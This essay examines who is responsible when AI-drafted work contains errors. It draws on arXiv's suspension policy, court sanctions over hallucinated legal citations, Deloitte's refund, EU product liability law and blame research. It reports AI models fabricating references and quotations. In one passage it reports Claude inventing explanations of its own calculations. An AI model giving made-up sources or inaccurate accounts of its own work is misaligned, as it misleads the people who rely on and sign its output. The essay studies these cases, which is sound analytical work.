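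Checking a reference takes about five minutes, so checking them all would take 20 hours. The employee had two hours, enough to check 24. If she picked them at random, she had a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four fakes, and finding one would have been a good reason to hold the report back. Her chance of finding all four was less than 1 in 10,000.

| | Part in causing the error | Chance to catch it | Likely blame | Likely consequences |
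|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting AI | Made up the references | Good if it could search a library catalogue | Some, mostly aimed at its developer | None for the model, and for the developer whatever contract and law provide |
| Reviewing AI | None | Good with the same catalogue, poor without it | Little | The same |
| Employee | Accepted the draft | 35% for at least one fake | Probably the most, because she signed | Discipline or a damaged reputation |
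| Employer | Set the deadline | Nearly certain if it had allowed 20 hours | Some, mainly from the client | A refund or a new report |

The employee's position would be worse if the mistake were a total that the AI had calculated from records she wasn't allowed to open. With more time, she could have checked every reference, but she still couldn't have found the error in the total. A reviewer can therefore lack a realistic chance of catching a mistake because she has too little time or because she has too little access and knowledge, and these problems need different remedies.

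### Why a model can't be an author

Research journals assign some of the responsibility for mistakes in advance by deciding who can be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Because the tool isn't a legal entity, it also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

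In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). The committee holds people ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI, and tells them to disclose which tool they used and for what. The same principles apply to peer reviewers and editors, so a reviewer who passes on an AI's mistaken criticism is responsible for the mistake.

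Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author of his physics paper, but arXiv, where physicists post papers before peer review, forbids it. His acknowledgements state that Claude performed all the calculations and that Schwartz is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper". This openly separates the first of the four questions from the last.

He accepts the reason for the ban, but adds that graduate students often appear as authors of papers they can't fully understand, and that everyone knows the senior scientist is really at fault if something is wrong. So human authorship doesn't guarantee that each author can answer for everything in a paper.

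Taking responsibility can mean explaining and defending the work when somebody challenges it, or bearing the consequences if it is wrong. The first meaning is a weaker reason to ban AI authorship than the rules suggest. Claude could explain many of its steps when asked, although it invented some of the explanations. Many human co-authors couldn't explain a colleague's part of a paper. The second meaning is a better reason for the ban. A model loses nothing if it is suspended, because it has no career, savings or reputation of its own. Its developer has these, or their corporate equivalents, but has normally never seen the paper.

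### arXiv's one-year suspension

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced consequences for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, however the authors produced it. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator must first flag a suspected case, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal.

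The penalty Dietterich announced, as quoted by 404 Media, is a one-year ban, after which arXiv will accept the author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can request reinstatement after the year. arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases" and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

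arXiv acts only on "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the output. Examples are references to papers that don't exist and remarks the model left in the text, such as a note to replace illustrative numbers with real ones. Schwartz's early draft, with its wrong central formula, would not have met this standard, whereas a single invented reference might have. Dietterich's reasoning is that authors who skipped such an easy check can't be trusted on anything else in the paper. That is a fair inference about the authors, but it means that the penalty depends on how easily arXiv can prove an error, and hardly at all on how much damage the error does.

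arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. This is less harsh than it sounds, because any co-author can look up a reference, even one who can't follow the mathematics. For a team of thousands, Sigurðsson says, arXiv would not suspend everybody. It would leave the collaboration to identify and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance, though arXiv might suspend that person too. The exception is a sensible admission that a signature on such a paper can't mean personal checking.

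The errors are common enough to make enforcement difficult. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported arXiv's decision but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale.

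Yin found the problem especially pronounced among small and early-career teams. They have fewer people to do the checking, and would probably find it harder to get the peer-reviewed acceptances needed after a suspension. A uniform penalty may therefore harm them most, although beginners are as able to look up a reference as professors are.

Elsewhere, the consequences vary. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a government-funded study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. The journal retracted the study, and the researcher received a three-year ban on journal publications. Researchers at a Korean science institute withdrew their paper soon after publication because an AI had made up 11 of its references. Cho Kyung-hyun, an AI researcher at New York University, apologised publicly for invented references in a conference paper he co-authored.

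### Lawyers who signed without checking

Courts have had to decide who on a team is responsible for an AI's mistakes. In one case, lawyers for Alabama's former prison commissioner filed two motions containing a total of five false citations. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama traces how the citations got into the motions.

William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, against the firm's policy. Cranford read the additions for grammar and typos, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he hadn't known about the AI and didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added, so he missed the mistake because of Reeves's rank, not because he trusted AI.

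Reeves said he alone was responsible and asked the court not to punish his colleagues. The court publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and the head of their practice group, William Lunsford. It also removed all three from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. It did not sanction two other lawyers whose names appeared under the motions. Cranford said one of them had been listed by mistake.

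The court also released the firm. Judge Anna Manasco wrote that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. An employer who had made checking impossible would have had a weaker claim to have acted reasonably.

The court chose a heavy penalty because it thought reprimands and modest fines weren't deterring anyone. In *Reasonable or Overreach*, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), a retired judge and a law professor, use the case to ask whether harsh sanctions are justified when fake citations typically do little substantive harm. They want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. The direct harm here does look small. Both sides agreed that the prisoner who had brought the case would give a deposition, and three of the four false citations in one motion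 concerned only the deposition's timing. But the opposing lawyers and the court still had to search for cases that didn't exist.

In a New York trademark case, a judge held a lawyer responsible for false citations in a brief he had reviewed with AI. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* describes Steven Feldman's first brief as "peppered with false citations". Fourteen of its 60 cases didn't exist. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that Feldman put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Two later filings, including his response to the court's order to explain the first false citations, contained more. Failla held that even if she believed his whole explanation, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases he hadn't read.

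In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, so the client lost the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. In October, Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the false citations. The client still bore the heaviest loss, although clients usually depend on their lawyers to check citations.

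In another New York case, a lawyer let other people use his court account to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief contained a sentence in which an AI introduced a "more coherent version" of the text. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) explains that the court based its first sanctions on grounds other than the AI text, including the lawsuit's improper purpose and the lawyer's abandonment of a duty he couldn't delegate. It treated the AI text as evidence that he had abandoned that duty. The court held the client and the lawyer jointly liable for the financial penalty.

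Judges sometimes ask who else could have caught the error. A federal appeals court did so in *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026, after a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases that he said he had copied from another brief. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), the court admonished him but went no further, because he was contrite, the mistake was unintentional, and the legal standard in question was undisputed. It also criticised the opposing lawyers, to a lesser degree, for not noticing the false citations.

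The closest court case to the employee with two hours comes from Delaware. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules through AI-generated citations in a brief. One of them, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The late delivery didn't excuse him from the violation, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

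These cases are a poor guide to errors that are hard to detect. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and the appeals court remarked that this has never been easier. None of the judges had to decide how responsible a signer is for a mistake that a careful check would have missed.

### When the employer or the developer pays

Clients usually contract with a firm, so the firm can owe a refund no matter which employee made the mistake. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report commissioned by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report reviewed the computer system behind penalties for welfare recipients.

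Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a Deloitte report cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte's refund settled matters with its client but did not compensate outsiders such as Rudge for the time they had spent finding the errors.

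Product liability law can make the developer pay. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Somebody injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

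The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The consultancy's client couldn't use it to recover money wasted because of a bad report.

A patient may be injured because defective diagnostic software misread a scan and the doctor who signed the result was careless too. Under the directive, the doctor's failure doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of that money from the doctor under national law. The patient therefore doesn't have to wait while the two argue about their shares.

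### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that outsiders blame the human more when a person and a machine both make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian and divided the blame between the two drivers who shared control of each car. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

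In a study of automated cars by Awad and colleagues, when only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worry that the public will therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

A mistake in a signed AI draft resembles the second situation, because the machine made it and the person failed to stop it. If people judge documents as they judge crashes, they will blame the signer more than the machine. But readers may blame a machine more when its job was to write the text than when it shared the driving, and the car experiments can't show whether they do.

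People can also blame a professional for disagreeing with a machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. Different groups read that the radiologist had worked without AI, that an AI had missed the problem too, or that an AI had found it.

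In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. The AI's disagreement clearly hurt the radiologist, but its agreement gave little or no protection, since the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. The cancer case showed the same pattern.

Some participants were also told how often the AI raised false alarms. In the brain bleed case, this brought the share siding with the patient back to about half. This information matters because jurors see only the alarm that turned out to be right, while the radiologist may have dismissed dozens that were wrong. The participants each read a short summary online, whereas a real jury hears both sides and discusses the case.

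Reviewers who expect to be blamed for overruling an AI will probably accept more of its flags, including the wrong ones. A rule meant to make people more careful could therefore add errors to the work. A record of the AI's false alarms would give reviewers some defence when they overrule it.

### Accountability within a team

Colleagues deal with most mistakes among themselves, without involving a court or the press. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code, then observed focus groups in which engineers reviewed code first with colleagues and later with a language model.

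The engineers named their personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and concern for their reputation. When colleagues reviewed the code, responsibility for its quality moved from the author to the group, because the reviewers also had something to lose. Review by a language model interrupted this shift. The engineers didn't feel they could be accountable to a model, and it couldn't share responsibility with them.

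This small qualitative study didn't measure whether code with AI review had more faults. But it describes a loss that detection rates don't measure. A company that replaces a colleague's review with an AI's may find the same number of errors and still lose the second person who would have felt responsible for the errors that were missed. That loss could be large at companies where there are more pull requests than human reviewers can handle.

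Co-authors often can't tell which passages a colleague produced with AI. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek built an editor that makes AI use visible to everybody (*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, 2026). A writer can set up an agent, give it tasks from a shared list, or call on it in a comment. Each agent's answers appear as comments, and other writers can look up which passages it selected and the reasons it gave.

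Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week on their writing projects. They fitted the agents into their existing habits of authorship and control rather than treating them as team members. They regarded an agent's profile as belonging to the person who wrote it, but treated the finished agent and its output as shared property. So if a badly worded profile leads an agent to give wrong advice, and another writer adopts that advice, the two writers can reasonably blame each other.

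The writers kept control partly because of the editor's design. Lehmann and colleagues deliberately prevented agents from changing the text, so a person had to act on every suggestion. Teams whose agents rewrite documents directly may behave differently. The record of tasks would still help show who asked for what, but it can't show whether the person who accepted the answer had read it.

### Who should answer when nobody could have known

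The simplest approach is to hold the signer fully responsible, as arXiv and the courts do. Readers then know whom to ask, nobody has to work out which model wrote which sentence, and the signer has a strong reason to check the work or refuse to sign it.

The employee with two hours could not have checked the work, so the case for holding her fully responsible has to be that she should have refused to sign it. A lawyer can ask a court for more time, and a professional body may support one who refuses an order to file unread citations. A junior consultant who refuses may lose the assignment to somebody less careful. Full responsibility is fair to the extent that the signer can refuse without being ruined. The case for it is weakest when the error is a wrong total from closed records, because the signer may have had no reason to suspect it.

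In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can unfairly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. She named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators had to act on confusing information from systems they only partly controlled.

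The employee fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone well. Her signature makes her the obvious person to blame, while the deadline and the missing catalogue search get less attention. The experiment with shared cars also fits, since participants blamed the machine less when the person had failed too. But a person isn't in a crumple zone just because an AI made the mistake. Reeves had ample control, since he chose the tool, broke his firm's policy and could have checked five citations in under an hour. Elish's idea describes how blame can be misplaced, and it needs a separate account of who deserves the blame.

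Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is responsible for a machine's mistake. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it will do, so holding any of them responsible may be unfair even when the harm is serious. Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have more flexible ways of holding each other responsible than this argument assumes. Others point out that someone always decides to use the machine and can be responsible for that decision.

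The four invented references don't leave a gap in responsibility. Everyone involved could have known that language models make up references, and the employer chose a schedule that left no time to check for them. But perhaps nobody deserves blame for the wrong total if the developer had tested the software properly, the employer had good reason to trust it, and the employee couldn't see the records.

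Even when nobody is to blame for a mistake, somebody can still owe the victim a correction and a refund. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, allows for this by treating blame, the duty to explain oneself, accountability to the public and the duty to prevent harm as separate problems. Product liability works similarly, because the manufacturer pays for a defect without anyone having to show that it behaved badly.

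The remaining position divides responsibility among the developer, the organisation that uses the system, and the person who works with it. Critics fear that when everybody shares responsibility, each party will blame the others. The division needs a principle, and a reasonable one is to ask what each party could have prevented and what doing so would have required.

The employer could have prevented all four false references by allowing 20 hours of checking. The developer could have prevented 3.6 on average by building in an automatic catalogue search that caught 90% of fakes. The employee could have found 0.4 on average in her two hours. These figures add up to eight, twice the number of errors, because more than one party could have prevented the same mistake. Two people who could each have stopped an accident can both be fully to blame for it, but the client should be compensated only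 once, so contracts or courts have to divide the cost.

On this principle, most of the responsibility for the references belongs to the employer and the developer. The employee's share grows if she hid how little she had checked. She can sign a note saying that she looked up 24 of the 240 references and had no access to the client records. If the employer removes that note and sends the report, the employer has chosen to rely on unchecked work.
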